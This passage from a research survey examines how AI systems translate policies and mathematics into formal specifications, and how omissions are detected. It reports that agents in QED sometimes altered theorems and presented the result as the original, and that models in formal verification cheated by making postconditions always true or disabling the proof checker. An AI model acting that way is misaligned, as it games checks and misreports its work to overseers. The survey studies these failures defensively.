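A model can also mistranslate a source by writing what it expects instead of what is there. *FaithformBench* (2026) takes valid steps from mathematical arguments, automatically introduces faults into them, and gives both versions to autoformalization systems. A faithful system would keep the fault in the formal version. All the fine-tuned systems showed high rates of "silent correction", meaning that they corrected the fault in the formal statement. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did this significantly less. A silent correction in mathematics at least produces a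 true statement, but in a company policy the same habit could replace an unusual condition with a more familiar one. This would weaken the rule if the familiar condition were less strict.

### Agents that change the statement

In some documented cases, models have changed the theorem they were asked to prove. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of several AI agents for proving open mathematical problems, reports that the models sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion, restricted the domain or proved a special case, and then presented the result as the original theorem. The proof of the altered statement could be entirely correct. The system's developers also found that a single checking agent tended to miss critical issues when it had too many duties, from checking citations to checking the logic of each step.

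In formal verification, Bursuc and colleagues screen for several kinds of cheating, including replacing a postcondition with one that is always true and using commands that switch off the proof checker. To prevent this, they stopped the model from editing the specification and rejected outputs that contained forbidden commands. A hand audit after these checks found no further cheating.

Locking the specification works when a trusted one already exists. A system that translates a policy has to write the specification itself, so its developers can't lock it from the start. They can separate translation from proof, so that the agent trying to prove the code can't revise the translated rule. This removes the incentive to loosen the rule to get a proof, but it doesn't restore any condition the translator has already dropped.

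## Whether omissions are harder to notice than other errors

Language models seem to miss omissions more often than other errors, at least when someone asks them for a single overall verdict. There is less evidence about people, and it doesn't show the same difference. There is reason to expect omissions to be harder to notice, because a missing condition such as "anonymized" leaves no wrong symbol for a reviewer to point to, as there would be if the formula said "or" where the policy says "and".

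### Missing lines in poems and code

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. It scored the answers with F1, so a model could not do well by copying out the whole original.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code changes, where no model got above 40%. Reasoning helped a little, raising Gemini's average from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9% to 69.6%. These results are poor because, as Fu and colleagues point out, a simple program could solve the task by comparing the two files.

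Three of the models also took a reversed test, in which they had to find lines that the researchers had inserted. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. When they had to find missing lines, they scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code changes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter. Such a line stands out in a code change even to someone who has never seen the original, while finding a deleted line always requires checking against the original.

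Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a transformer model weighs the parts of its input as it produces each word. A deleted line has no position in the text, so the model cannot attend to it. To test this, they put the marker "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

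That fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a marker shows where to look and would help any reader, whether or not it uses a transformer's attention. Claude still scored only 64.9% on code changes with the markers in place, so locating the gap was not its only difficulty.

In a further test that varied the number of deletions, models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is discouraging because a translated policy has probably lost one or two conditions, not a tenth of its text. Part of the effect may come from how F1 is calculated, since a few wrongly listed lines lower the score more when few lines are missing.

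The models in this test date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. Even a perfect score today would be weak evidence of how well a model notices omissions in translated policies, because a formula can't be matched line by line against its source. Fu and colleagues similarly note that solving their benchmark would not show that a model can handle missing meaning.

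### Missing facts in clinical notes

Comparing a doctor's note with a transcript of the consultation is closer to comparing a formula with a policy, because the note restates the transcript in other words and no simple program can find what it lacks. Software now drafts many such notes, and three published audits found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether an LLM judge that reads both the transcript and the note can detect these omissions.

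The researchers first needed notes with known errors. Clinicians' notes were a poor starting point because all 98 that they audited differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered. So the researchers had models extract the facts from each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and introduced one error into a copy of each. This produced 500 pairs, each with a flawed note and its intact version. The main tests used 495 of them, with 293 omissions and 202 additions or alterations.

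Facts were hard to remove completely. In the intact notes, 32% of facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. It rejected most of the others because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices. The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked it once, or asked it eight times and combined the answers.

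The first measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower than its intact version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations, and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

In practice a reviewer has no intact version of the note to compare against, so it is more useful to compare how often the judge flags flawed notes and intact ones. The two yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40% and 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the intact notes. The best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the intact ones, barely better than flagging at random.

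How much an omission matters makes some difference to whether judges notice it, but not enough to explain the gap. Even on omissions that the researchers' rubric graded as critical, the best design reached only 0.68.

The difference also appeared with a second family of judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran two of the eight designs, scored 0.95 and 0.96 on additions and alterations but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of its designs was usable on single notes, flagging 19.9% of those with omissions and 2.1% of the intact ones. So the gap between omissions and other errors seems more general than the near-total failure to flag single notes.

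Hussain and others, cited by Fox and colleagues, found the opposite in work on mental-health chatbots, though their measure depends on how common each kind of error is.

### Asking differently and checking facts one by one

None of the three design choices made much difference. Asking about completeness and using a score each raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 on average, and asking eight times instead of once added about 0.04.

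Changing the wording of the prompt helped in one case. A judge that the researchers' company uses in production was instructed that omissions are not errors. Deleting this line reduced the share of omissions it flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of intact notes under all three wordings. The researchers also used GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts based on the mistakes they produce, but its improvements disappeared on consultations that were not used in the rewriting.

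Asking many closed questions worked better than asking the open question "is anything missing?" Fox and colleagues built a pipeline in which one model lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then checks whether the note contains each of the roughly 38 remaining facts. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

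Their other method takes one call per run. One of GEPA's prompts instructed the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one, but during the search the judge had no room to reason, so it could hardly follow that instruction. With a larger reasoning budget, the same prompt became the best detector in the study. The researchers ran it three times on each note and flagged the note if at least two scores were below 10.

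| Method | Discrimination on omissions | Discrimination on additions and alterations | Notes with omissions flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.50 | 0.88 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked eight times | 0.59 | 0.87 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, scored, asked eight times | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
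| Pipeline with a verdict on each fact | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks facts | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better methods miss most omissions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes contain an omission. The pipeline would flag about 25 of these and 24 intact notes, so about half of its alarms would be false. The single prompt would flag about 37 of them and 56 intact notes. The pipeline's alarms are easier to check because each includes the missing fact, whereas the single prompt returns only a score. But the pipeline cost $0.45 per note, about ten times as much as the single prompt.

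Giving the judge a list of facts solves only part of the problem. In a smaller test on 151 pairs, the plain scoring judge reached 0.57 on omissions. It reached 0.63 when its prompt included the list but still asked for one overall score. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79.

How the verdicts are combined also matters. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average, and the average share of facts present was 95.3% for intact notes and 92.9% for flawed ones. A threshold on this average that flagged 2.1% of intact notes caught 7.6% of the omissions. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts. Summarizing a translated policy as "95% of conditions covered" has the same problem, because the missing 5% may include a critical condition.

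With a larger reasoning budget, the plain scoring judge improved from 0.57 to 0.67, matching the prompt that lists facts. It is therefore unclear how much listing facts helps when a judge can reason at length. The extra reasoning also improved detection of additions and alterations, so a gap remained between those errors and omissions.

A verdict on each fact can miss additions and alterations, which is reflected in the pipeline's score of 0.66 on them. An invented statement does not make any real fact absent, so the pipeline has no basis for flagging it. Similarly, a check that looks only for missing conditions would pass the records rule with "by email" added to its trigger.

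One objection to these results is that the pipeline resembles the procedure that created the test, since both list facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues answer that a cruder fact-checking method with entirely different prompts also did well on omissions, scoring 0.82. It scored only 0.67 on additions and alterations, so the usual asymmetry depends on the judge's task and isn't a fixed property of the model. But this method flagged nearly every intact note until the researchers adjusted its threshold.

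On a harder test of 261 real notes from commercial products, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which an earlier audit had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because the audit could have missed omissions. Still, a threshold that works on constructed examples evidently doesn't carry over to real ones, so a company would have to reset it using its own documents. The researchers sell evaluation tools, and one of them, a physician, checked the judges' verdicts, so independent replication would be valuable.

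### When the fact is still there somewhere

Both methods fail when the main statement of a fact is removed but a second full statement remains elsewhere. The researchers made 57 of the 293 flawed notes this way. The pipeline flagged none of them. The single prompt flagged four, or 7%, which is about how often it flags intact notes.

This happens because the judge has to decide whether the note contains the fact, and it does. But the surviving statement is usually in the wrong place, under a different heading in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection. For example, an examination finding may disappear from the examination section while the doctor's assessment still refers to it. Someone who reads only the examination section will think the doctor found nothing.

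A clinician could reasonably say that such a note isn't missing anything, and this kind of omission loses less information than any other in the test. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

The equivalent problem in a formal specification could be worse, because a doctor who reads the whole note can still recover the fact, while a verifier checks only what the rules require. Suppose the translation of the records policy loses N from the main rule, but "anonymized" still appears in the list of definitions, in a comment, and in a separate rule about marketing exports. A judge that looks for anonymization in the specification will find it. But the verifier ignores comments, and a definition requires nothing until a rule uses it, so every transfer other than a marketing export can include names.

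Sometimes, though, the remaining statement of a condition is enough to enforce it. If another rule required anonymization for every transfer without a court order, the specification would not permit any additional transfers, just as two of the dialysis requirements were redundant. A useful check therefore has to establish which rule imposes the condition and when that rule applies, rather than whether the condition appears.

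### Answer keys with missing answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found a similar asymmetry in answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. One set of questions listed 15 words and asked for all those with a simple property, such as a double letter. A program can work out the complete answer, so the correct key is not in dispute. They added a wrong item to some keys, removed a right item from others, and had models review them. Models caught the added items six to seven times as often as the missing ones.

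That ratio partly reflects how often models report errors in intact keys. Subtracting those false alarms leaves a detection rate on the word-property questions of 30 percentage points for added items and 9 for missing ones, and the margin of error for the missing items includes zero. On synonym questions, models found the missing item less often than they raised a false alarm on an intact key. The synonym result is weaker evidence because the reference dictionary lacks some valid synonyms, so some of the false alarms may have been correct.

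Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on how attention works. A reviewer can test an added word on its own by checking it for a double letter. To find a missing word, the reviewer has to work out which words belong on the list, which is the same task as writing the answer key. Models are worse at writing answer keys than at judging single words. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 93% when judging one word at a time but 67% when listing all the right words. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96% and 88%.

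With reasoning on, both models scored above 96% at listing the words, presumably because they could go through the candidates one at a time. This suggests that reasoning would also help them find missing items in simple keys. Reasoning helps less reliably when no short rule generates the answers. When the two models wrote test suites for programming problems, reasoning raised Opus's F1 from 65% to 86%, but GPT-5.1 did not improve.

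If reviewers miss omissions more often than other errors, each round of review will make omissions a larger share of the errors that remain. Suppose a batch of translations has ten omissions and ten wrong statements, and each review catches 10% of the omissions and 60% of the wrong statements. After one review, about nine omissions and four wrong statements remain. After two, there are about eight omissions and fewer than two wrong statements. An organization that saw so few wrong statements in its reviewed specifications could easily conclude that they had few errors of any kind.

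The comparison with silent weakening is imperfect, because a key with a missing answer is too strong and rejects something it should accept, whereas a rule with a missing requirement is too weak and accepts something it should reject. In a list of every state the records rule allows, the version without N would have one more entry than the faithful version. The omission in the formula thus becomes an addition to the list, which is the kind of error that models find more easily. Showing a reviewer what the rule allows may therefore help more than asking for a closer reading of the formula.

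### Whether people have the same weakness

The most relevant study of people, however, suggests that they miss many errors, but not that they miss omissions in particular. Biro and others (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, between a quarter and a third of each. Unlike someone checking a formula against a policy, they had no source document to compare with the text.

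A study of radiologists had similar results. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, planted 64 errors in a set of 100 Chinese reports, which 12 radiologists proofread. Adding up the results for all 12 gives 89 of 144 omissions found (61.8%) and 60 of 96 insertions (62.5%). Insertions here include wrong words as well as added ones. Experience made a much larger difference than the type of error. Senior radiologists found 67% to 92% of the omissions, while residents found 42% to 50%.

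The set contains only 12 omissions and 8 insertions. The article also gives conflicting omission rates for one resident, 25% in the text and 42% in a table, but using the lower figure would change the combined rate by only about one percentage point.

The task was also fairly easy, because many of the omissions left a contradiction behind. A radiology report describes the findings and then summarizes them in an "impression". If the findings mention fluid in a sinus but the impression calls the study normal, the reader can see the mismatch without looking at the scan. Deleting "no" from "no fracture" can leave a similar conflict. A formula has no second section that repeats its conditions, so a reader can find a missing condition only by comparing the formula with the policy.

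When omissions left such traces, the models did not show the usual asymmetry either. DeepSeek-R1 initially found 3 of the 12 omissions and 2 of the 8 insertions. Given six example reports, it found all 12 omissions and 4 of the 8 insertions. Its instructions defined an omission as a discrepancy between the findings and the impression, such as a lesion that appears only in the findings. Like the fact lists in the clinical-note study, this definition gave the model something specific to look for.

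Psychology offers a reason to expect people to have trouble noticing what is missing. In the feature-positive effect, people and animals learn more easily that the presence of a feature signals something than that its absence does. For example, a pigeon learns to peck when a dot appears sooner than it learns to peck when the dot is missing. But the effect concerns learning from repeated trials, whereas a reviewer with a written policy already knows which conditions to expect. It therefore makes it plausible that human reviewers find omissions harder to notice than other errors, but does not show that they do.

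The term "omission error" has a different meaning in research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines. There it means failing to act because the machine gave no warning, while a "commission error" means following the machine's wrong advice. An engineer who approves a weak rule because the verifier reported no problem makes an omission error in this sense, even if the fault in the rule is an "or" that should be "and".

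### What carries over to formal specifications

These experiments used poems, code changes, word lists, medical notes and messages. None of them asked a reviewer to find a missing condition in a logical formula, so applying their results to specifications takes some judgement. (Experiments with STL formulas do test human review directly, but they ask whether people can tell what a specification guarantees, not which kinds of error they overlook.)

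In some respects, omissions should be easier to notice in formulas than in clinical notes. A doctor can properly leave many details out of a note, so a judge has to decide whether each absence matters. A translated policy should include every requirement that another rule doesn't already cover. A single rule is also short. The records rule has three requirements and one exemption, and a person or a model can check four items more reliably than 38.

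But a translation can include a condition and still weaken it. Checking for a list of facts would have caught few of GPT-4o's errors on the aerospace requirements, because most were in how it combined the statements. For formal rules, the list would have to cover relations as well as names: that all three conditions must hold together, that each approval belongs to one particular transfer, and that the log entry must appear within an hour. The clinical method extends naturally to checking specifications clause by clause against such lists, but the clinical results don't show how well this would work.

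The evidence for models is strong enough to act on. An open question such as "is this translation complete?" is a poor test, and a judge's "yes" is weak evidence. It is too early to say whether human reviewers also find omissions harder to notice. A fair experiment would put omissions and other errors into the same formulas and match them by how much they weaken the rule. In the records rule, for example, dropping N allows one extra state, and replacing N with "A or N" allows the same state, because A is already required. If reviewers caught the replacement more often than the omission, the difference would have to come from how the two rules are written, since both permit the same states.

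## Back-translation and round-trip checks

Back-translation turns a formal specification into English so that a person or a model can compare it with the source rule, which is easier when both are in the same language. The method relies on models being better at translating formal specifications into English than the reverse. Amster and colleagues cite an observation from 2022 that Codex, an early OpenAI model, translated formal mathematics into English far more reliably than English into formal mathematics. If that also holds for policies, most differences between the back-translation and the source will come from the formula rather than from translating it into English.

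Researchers have built two kinds of check that use back-translation. In the first, a judge compares the back-translation with the source rule. In the second, a round-trip check, a model formalizes the back-translation again and a solver compares the two formal versions. The solver's answer is exact, but neither version is compared with the source rule.

### Both checks on the records rule

Suppose a model drops N from the records rule and produces (S ∧ ¬C) → (A ∧ L). A back-translator that has never seen the policy would write something like "records may leave the company only if the transfer is approved and logged, unless a court orders it." A judge can then compare two short sentences, and only the original contains the word "anonymized". Judges often miss omissions, so it could still overlook the difference, but the two sentences are enough to reveal it.

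In the round trip, a model formalizes that sentence and again gets (S ∧ ¬C) → (A ∧ L). The solver finds the two formulas equivalent, so the translation passes.

A round-trip check translates the first formula into English and then back into a second formula, and a solver tests whether the two are equivalent. The source rule isn't used after the first formula is produced, so if the later steps work properly, the formulas will match even if the first one misstates the rule. A formula that has lost a condition probably passes at least as often as a faithful one, because the later steps have less to get wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues mention earlier work by Karia and others, who used a similar loop to measure how well models translate. That loop starts from formulas generated by a program, which are correct by definition, whereas a formula translated from a policy may already be wrong.

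A round trip can expose the missing condition only if a later step puts it back. For example, the back-translator might write "approved, anonymized and logged" because data policies usually include a similar condition. The second formula would then include N, and the solver would find the state in which an approved and logged record goes out with the customer's name on it. But the judge would miss the omission, because the back-translation would now match the policy.

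| What the back-translator writes | Judge comparing the two English texts | Solver comparing the two formulas |
|---|---|---|
| "approved and logged" | can see that "anonymized" is missing | finds the formulas equivalent and passes them |
| "approved, anonymized and logged" | finds matching sentences and passes them | finds a state in which the formulas differ |

Running both checks on the same back-translation covers both cases and requires only one more model call and a quick solver query. Both checks can still miss the omission if the formal vocabulary has no predicate for anonymization. If the back-translator restored the word, the back-translation would pass the judge's check, but the second formalization would drop the word again and pass the solver's check too.

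### Round trips through Texas law

Amrollahi and colleagues tested the round trip on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the state's Parks and Wildlife Code. One model call formalizes the rule, a second translates the formula back into English, and a third formalizes that English. The calls share no memory but receive the same fixed vocabulary. Z3 then compares the two formulas in less than a second.

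If the formulas differ, the system gives a diagnoser model the source rule, both formulas and the back-translation, and asks it to identify the earliest step that changed the meaning. The system then corrects that step using a repair prompt that contains the model's explanation, and redoes the later steps. It repeats this process up to three times, stopping as soon as the solver finds the formulas equivalent.

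The table shows how many rules passed. "Regenerate everything" means starting again from the source rule, also up to three times.

| Rules and model | No repair | Regenerate everything | Diagnose and repair | Same, with Claude as diagnoser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 traffic rules, Claude Opus 4.6 | 67 | 97 | 128 | – |
| 150 traffic rules, GPT-5.2 | 92 | 127 | 124 | 136 |
| 77 wildlife rules, Claude Opus 4.6 | 48 | 63 | 66 | – |
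| 77 wildlife rules, GPT-5.2 | 51 | 65 | 60 | 72 |

GPT-5.2 produced no usable first formula for one of the wildlife rules. The pass counts stayed fairly stable when the researchers ran everything twice more, but Claude's small lead over regeneration on the wildlife rules disappeared.

With GPT-5.2, diagnosing the faulty step worked no better than starting again. The model traced the fault to the first formalization in 83% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. This seems to be mostly because the prompt told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the prompt instead told it to consider all three steps together, the shares fell to 9% and 16%. Using Claude as the diagnoser and GPT-5.2 for everything else also spread the diagnoses more evenly across the steps, and it gave the highest pass counts in the table.

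The diagnosis changed from 83% to 9% depending on the prompt's wording, so it is weak evidence of where the meaning was lost. For 11 failed rules from the Claude runs, one of the paper's authors marked the faulty step by hand without seeing the system's answer, and agreed with the system on 7.

In about three quarters of its diagnoses on traffic rules, Claude attributed the failure to the back-translation or the second formalization. Repairing either step leaves the first formula unchanged, and the repair prompt does not include the source rule. Much of the rise in passes from 67 to 128 therefore comes from getting the second formula to agree with the first. This removes false alarms, but the formula that someone would deploy is often no better than before.

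The paper's worked example shows this. A Texas rule forbids driving over an unprotected fire hose without the consent of the fire department official in command. The first formula requires the vehicle not to be on the roadway if a hose is present and the driver lacks consent. The second requires the vehicle to be stopped instead, so the solver reports a mismatch. The diagnoser correctly identifies the second formula as the faulty one, the repair changes "stopped" back to "not on the roadway", and the rule passes.

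But the back-translation in this example omits that the fire hose is unprotected, and it requires consent from "the fire department" rather than from the official in command. Amrollahi and colleagues call it a faithful paraphrase of the formula, so the formula has presumably lost both details. Losing "unprotected" makes the rule too strong, because it now covers hoses that a vehicle could safely cross. Accepting consent from anyone in the department makes it too weak. The round-trip check still passes, but someone comparing the two English sentences would have a good chance of noticing both changes.

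### Rules that would not pass

Four features recurred in the rules that no repair method could fix. In some rules, the vocabulary lacked a needed concept, and the two formalizations used different substitutes. One traffic rule refers to the ends of a safety zone, but the vocabulary could express only distance in general. In others, nested conditions joined by "and" and "or" were formalized differently each time. In rules with exceptions, the back-translator tended to restate "this duty does not apply when …" as a positive duty, which the next step formalized with the opposite meaning. The fourth feature was a threshold that depended on another quantity.

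These are mostly the same constructions that cause weak translations, so a rule that keeps failing deserves a person's attention. But the loop detects the problem only when the two formalizations differ. If both use the same substitute for a missing concept, or both reduce a night-time speed limit to a single number, the rule passes.

### What a pass is worth

Amrollahi and colleagues checked whether the rules that passed were faithful by comparing each back-translation with its source. They used a small language model trained for natural language inference, which estimates how likely one sentence is to follow from or contradict another. They counted a rule as having drifted if the model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated.

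About 16% of the passing rules had drifted, compared with about 29% of the failing ones. These figures pool every combination of model, legal code and repair method, so each rule counts several times. There was a similar gap before any repair (15% compared with 24%), so the gap isn't just a result of repair leaving the hardest rules unsolved. A pass is therefore some evidence that a rule hasn't drifted, probably because rules that are hard to translate once are also hard to translate the same way twice.

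The researchers inspected a few of the passing rules flagged for drift. A minority were false alarms, where the back-translation used different words for the same duty. Most had changed meaning, usually because an exemption had turned into an obligation. For example, one Texas provision lifts the duties of a driver being overtaken if passing on the right is permitted. Its back-translation imposes those duties whenever the passing is not on the right.

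The drift measure leaves out changes in one direction, where a text only gains or only loses content, although these matter most for silent weakening. They were recorded under the labels "Strengthened" and "Weakened". Rules that passed the solver's check were no less likely to be labelled "Weakened" (10.7%) than rules that failed it (9.7%).

The labels appear to be reversed. Amrollahi and colleagues define "Weakened" as a case where the back-translation implies the source but the source does not imply the back-translation. Such a back-translation demands more than the source. The records rule without N demands less, since a policy that requires approval, anonymization and logging implies one that requires approval and logging, but not the reverse. Under the published definitions, this weaker rule would be labelled "Strengthened". That label covered 21.7% of passes and only 15.5% of failures.

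The researchers attribute the excess to wordy back-translations of correct formulas, which the inference model treats as stricter than the source. But a stricter text implies its source, so it would meet the definition of "Weakened". The confusion seems to begin with their remark that nothing is lost if the source implies the back-translation, when that implication shows that nothing has been added.

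The one-fifth figure is not a reliable estimate of how many passing rules lost a condition, because the inference model has known weaknesses on legal text and the code may not match the published definitions. Under either reading, however, lost content was at least as common among passing rules as among failing ones, as one would expect from a check that never refers back to the source.

In a small human check, an author with formal-methods training compared 25 formulas from the Claude runs with their source rules, without seeing the solver's verdict. Of the 14 that had passed the round trip, 13 were faithful and one was slightly off. Of the 11 that had failed, 8 were faithful and 3 were slightly off. None was seriously wrong. With one annotator and so few rules, the difference between the groups could easily be chance. It is clearer that most failing formulas were faithful, so an engineer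 who treated every failed round trip as a defect would spend a lot of time on good translations.

Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their check can miss omissions. If the first formalization drops one of several joined conditions and the second does the same, the formulas are equivalent but both wrong. They advise against using even output that passes the check in safety-critical applications unless a formal-methods expert reviews it.

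### A back-translator that never sees the requirement

The tool claimcheck, by Amster and colleagues, uses the other design. One model receives only the formal statement and describes in English what the statement guarantees. A separate judge receives that description and the original requirement, but not the formal statement, and decides whether the two express the same guarantee.

In one of the researchers' examples, the requirement is to remove the first element of a list. The contract instead requires the result to equal the list from its first position up to, but not including, its last. The contract has the right form, and some code will verify against it. The back-translation describes a result containing all elements except the last, and the judge rejects it because the requirement is to remove the first. Although the function is called "remove_front", the back-translator described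 the contract's content rather than what the name suggests.

The benchmark for claimcheck has 3,234 rows, each pairing a requirement with a formal statement. Of these, 362 are Dafny contracts adapted from CloverBench. The rest are problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, stated as theorems in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, three languages for machine-checked mathematics. The researchers made most of the faulty rows by altering correct pairs.

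If only the faulty formulas in a benchmark have been edited, a judge can score well by detecting signs of editing. Amster and colleagues therefore also rewrote faithful formulas without changing their meaning, for example by adding "and true" or by merging two postconditions into one. These controls make up 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful rows. For Dafny and Lean, the researchers kept a rewrite only if a prover confirmed that it was equivalent to the original.

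The evaluation compared claimcheck with a single call that shows a model both the requirement and the formula. Claimcheck's prompts also list harmless rewrites and typical mismatches, such as a missing condition, and this list could account for part of any advantage. A second version of the single call therefore included the same list. The scores below are the average of the percentage of faithful formulas accepted and the percentage of faulty ones rejected.

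| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with the same list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formula | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Against the equally informed single call, claimcheck gained between 4.2 and 6.0 points.

### Fewer false alarms, but not more defects found

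Most of that gain came from accepting faithful formulas more often. The share of faulty formulas that claimcheck rejected rose slightly on Dafny, from 92.3% to 94.5%, and fell by up to 3.3 points on Isabelle and Rocq. On Lean it fell from 95.9% to 88.4%.

Which method does better on Lean depends on which errors matter more. The averages imply that the single call wrongly rejected about 29% of the faithful Lean statements and claimcheck about 13%. Suppose a company has 1,000 translated rules, 100 of them faulty, and these rates apply. The single call would miss about 4 faulty rules and raise about 265 false alarms, while claimcheck would miss about 12 and raise about 113. Using claimcheck would save a reviewer about 150 needless checks but let through nearly three times as many faulty rules. For a policy on customer records, the extra checks may well be worth doing to catch more of the faulty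 rules.

A judge that sees the formula as well as the back-translation is somewhat stricter than one that sees only the back-translation. In the three mathematical languages, its acceptance rate for faithful formulas was 10 to 12 points lower. Its average score fell by less than half as much, so it must have caught slightly more of the faulty ones. Amster and colleagues treat this version as the weaker one, which is fair on their measure, but someone mainly worried about silent weakening could reasonably prefer it.

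The benefit also depends on the judge. The main results used Claude Sonnet 4.6. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, run without its reasoning mode, the informed single call scored 55.2 on Lean, and adding the back-translation raised this to 82.2. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge in the study, the informed single call scored between 92.2 and 95.6, and adding the back-translation changed the score by less than a point in every language. So back-translation seems to help mainly by sparing a weaker judge from reading formal notation. The comparison between judges used only the version where the judge also sees the formula, so a strong judge might still gain from the fully separated version.

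Amster and colleagues do not report separate detection rates for edits that weaken a specification, so it is unknown how well claimcheck finds them. Such edits are a small part of the benchmark. Most of the faulty Isabelle and Rocq statements (92% and 83%) negate the original outright, which the researchers call the easiest defect to catch. Only 92 of the faulty theorem statements replace "all" with "some", the only kind of edit to these statements that reliably weakens them. Other edits change a number or an inequality, which can weaken or strengthen a statement. None of the edits to theorem statements simply deletes a condition.

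The Dafny rows are closer to the problem because some contain weakened contracts. In one, the task is to swap two integers, but the faulty contract covers only the case where the first is zero. A blind back-translation should mention that restriction. The 94.5% detection rate on Dafny is encouraging, but it also covers altered descriptions and contracts that are wrong in other ways. Every item is also a single contract or theorem, short enough to take in at once, unlike a policy with dozens of connected rules.

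### Clover and a second formalization from the source

CloverBench comes from *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system that uses six tests to check a program, its formal contract and its description against one another. In one test, Dafny checks whether the code meets the contract. In the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one of the three items from another, and the system compares the result with the original.

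Using all six of its tests together, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples of textbook programs and rejected every deliberately incorrect one. According to Amster and colleagues, back-translation alone, which rebuilds the description from the contract, accepted all 60 correct originals but rejected only 40% to 70% of the incorrect examples in each class. GPT-4 gets three attempts at the description, and the test passes if any of them matches, which makes it more lenient.

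Another of the six tests avoids the round trip's blind spot because both contracts come from the source. GPT-4 writes a new contract from the original description without seeing the existing one, and Dafny tries to prove the two equivalent. This comparison is as exact as the one in a round trip. For the records rule, this means formalizing the policy twice, independently. If the first formula lacks N and the second includes it, the prover cannot show that they are equivalent.

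This works only if the two attempts don't make the same mistake. Models vary a good deal from run to run, which gives some reason for optimism. GPT-5.3-Codex's three attempts included both a correct specification and a failed one on about 41% of Agarwal and colleagues' contest tasks, and comparing them would have given a warning. On another 24%, all three attempts failed, and the wrong answers might not differ from each other. A condition that the vocabulary cannot express, or that the model habitually overlooks, would probably be missing every time.

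Clover's strictness depends on Sun and colleagues' requirement that each of the three items determine a unique result for every input. Policies rarely meet this requirement. A function that returns the largest number in a list does, but the records policy does not, because it rules out some transfers without specifying which of the permitted ones the company should make. In one of the six tests, GPT-4 rebuilds the code from the contract, which is a sensible way to detect a contract that specifies too little of a function's behavior. But many programs can comply with the same policy, so a rebuilt program that behaves differently from the original would not show that the policy's formula is too weak.

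### Where the round trip lost to a direct judge

*Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports the least favourable result for back-translation. It compares three ways of checking Lean translations of problems from China's college entrance exam, using human labels as the standard and DeepSeek-V3 in every role. Translating the formula back into words and comparing the two texts for similarity scored an F1 of 0.65. A judge that saw the problem and the formula together scored 0.85, and a method that rated each premise and conclusion separately scored 0.92.

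The two methods with lower scores behaved in opposite ways. The direct judge had a precision of 73% and a recall of 100%, while back-translation had a precision of 93% and a recall of 50%. The implications for safety depend on whether a "positive" is a faithful translation or a faulty one, and Yu and colleagues use the term inconsistently. In one place they write that low recall made back-translation miss many inconsistencies, which would make faulty translations the positives. Elsewhere they use "false positives" for faulty translations that passed.

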